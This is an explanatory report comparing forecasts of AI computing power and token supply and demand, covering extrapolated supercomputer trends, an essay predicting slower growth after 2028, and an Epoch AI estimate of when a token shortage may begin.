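Forecasts stated directly in computing power don't show the inputs behind their growth rate. Extending the rates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* for five years from Colossus 1 in early 2025 gives a machine with 2.1 million chips and 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2030. If each H100 in Colossus accounted for 1,275 watts of server power, annual doubling would take the power to about 8 gigawatts. The forecast would be wrong if any of these inputs grew more slowly than assumed, and 8 gigawatts is harder to arrange at one site than across many.

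*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits to training compute, starts from a faster trend. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, and its Abilene site was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs in 2026. The essay estimates that total 16-bit speed rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55 times a year. The number of packages rises about 19-fold (2.1 times a year), and the speed of each package rises 8-fold (1.7 times a year).

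The essay forecasts slower growth after 2028, and the change could be abrupt. If companies stopped adding packages to their largest systems, growth would fall from 3.55 times a year to about 1.7. If they kept spending constant, it would fall to between 1.3 and 1.5, the range of estimates for growth in performance per dollar. Part of the 1.7 rate comes from the second die in each Blackwell package, so it may also be hard to sustain.

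| Forecast | Unit | What it must also predict to give computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | gigawatts and dollars, US | capacity per watt or per dollar |
| JLL, reported by EconoTimes | gigawatts, all data centres | share used for AI, capacity per watt |
| Bogaart and colleagues | dollars, large cloud companies | share spent on chips, capacity per dollar |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, extended | FLOP/s of the largest machine | chips, power and money for one system |
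| *Slowdown After 2028* | 16-bit FLOP/s for training | spending and packages per system |
| Epoch AI on a compute shortage | tokens per second | model size and request length |

In the last forecast, from May 2026, Epoch AI compared supply growing 3.4-fold a year with demand that seems to be growing much faster. Google's token volume and an outside estimate for all providers have both grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was likely near.

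Epoch AI estimated demand at current prices by assuming that software engineers all use AI as much as today's heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI applied these rates to the 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers who use AI daily, and got 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. It estimated that Blackwell GPUs could supply 20 billion output tokens per second with short prompts and 500 million with very long ones.

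The time until demand overtakes supply is

years = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ growth in supply)

The next table uses both the 3.4-fold growth in Epoch AI's projection and the 4.6-fold growth that Li found for agent inference.

| Supply and demand, output tokens per second | Years until shortage at 3.4 | Years until shortage at 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion and 200 million | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 20 billion and 4 billion | 1.5 | 2.1 |
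| 500 million and 200 million | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 500 million and 4 billion | already short | already short |

The forecasts range from a shortage that already exists to one that starts in the early 2030s. Most of that range comes from the length of requests and the level of demand, while the choice of hardware measure shifts the date by a few months to a year and a half. Coding agents use long prompts, so the lower rows describe them better. The supply figures leave out chips other than Blackwell, which made up about 60% of the world's total by FLOP/s, so the dates are probably too early. Demand is also unlikely to keep growing tenfold a year, because four years of that would multiply token use by 10,000.

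Some signs of a shortage had appeared by May. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had cut users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives for off-peak use. Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models that are cheaper to run. If chipmakers also charged more, performance per dollar would grow more slowly than 49% a year, but performance per watt and per package would be unaffected.
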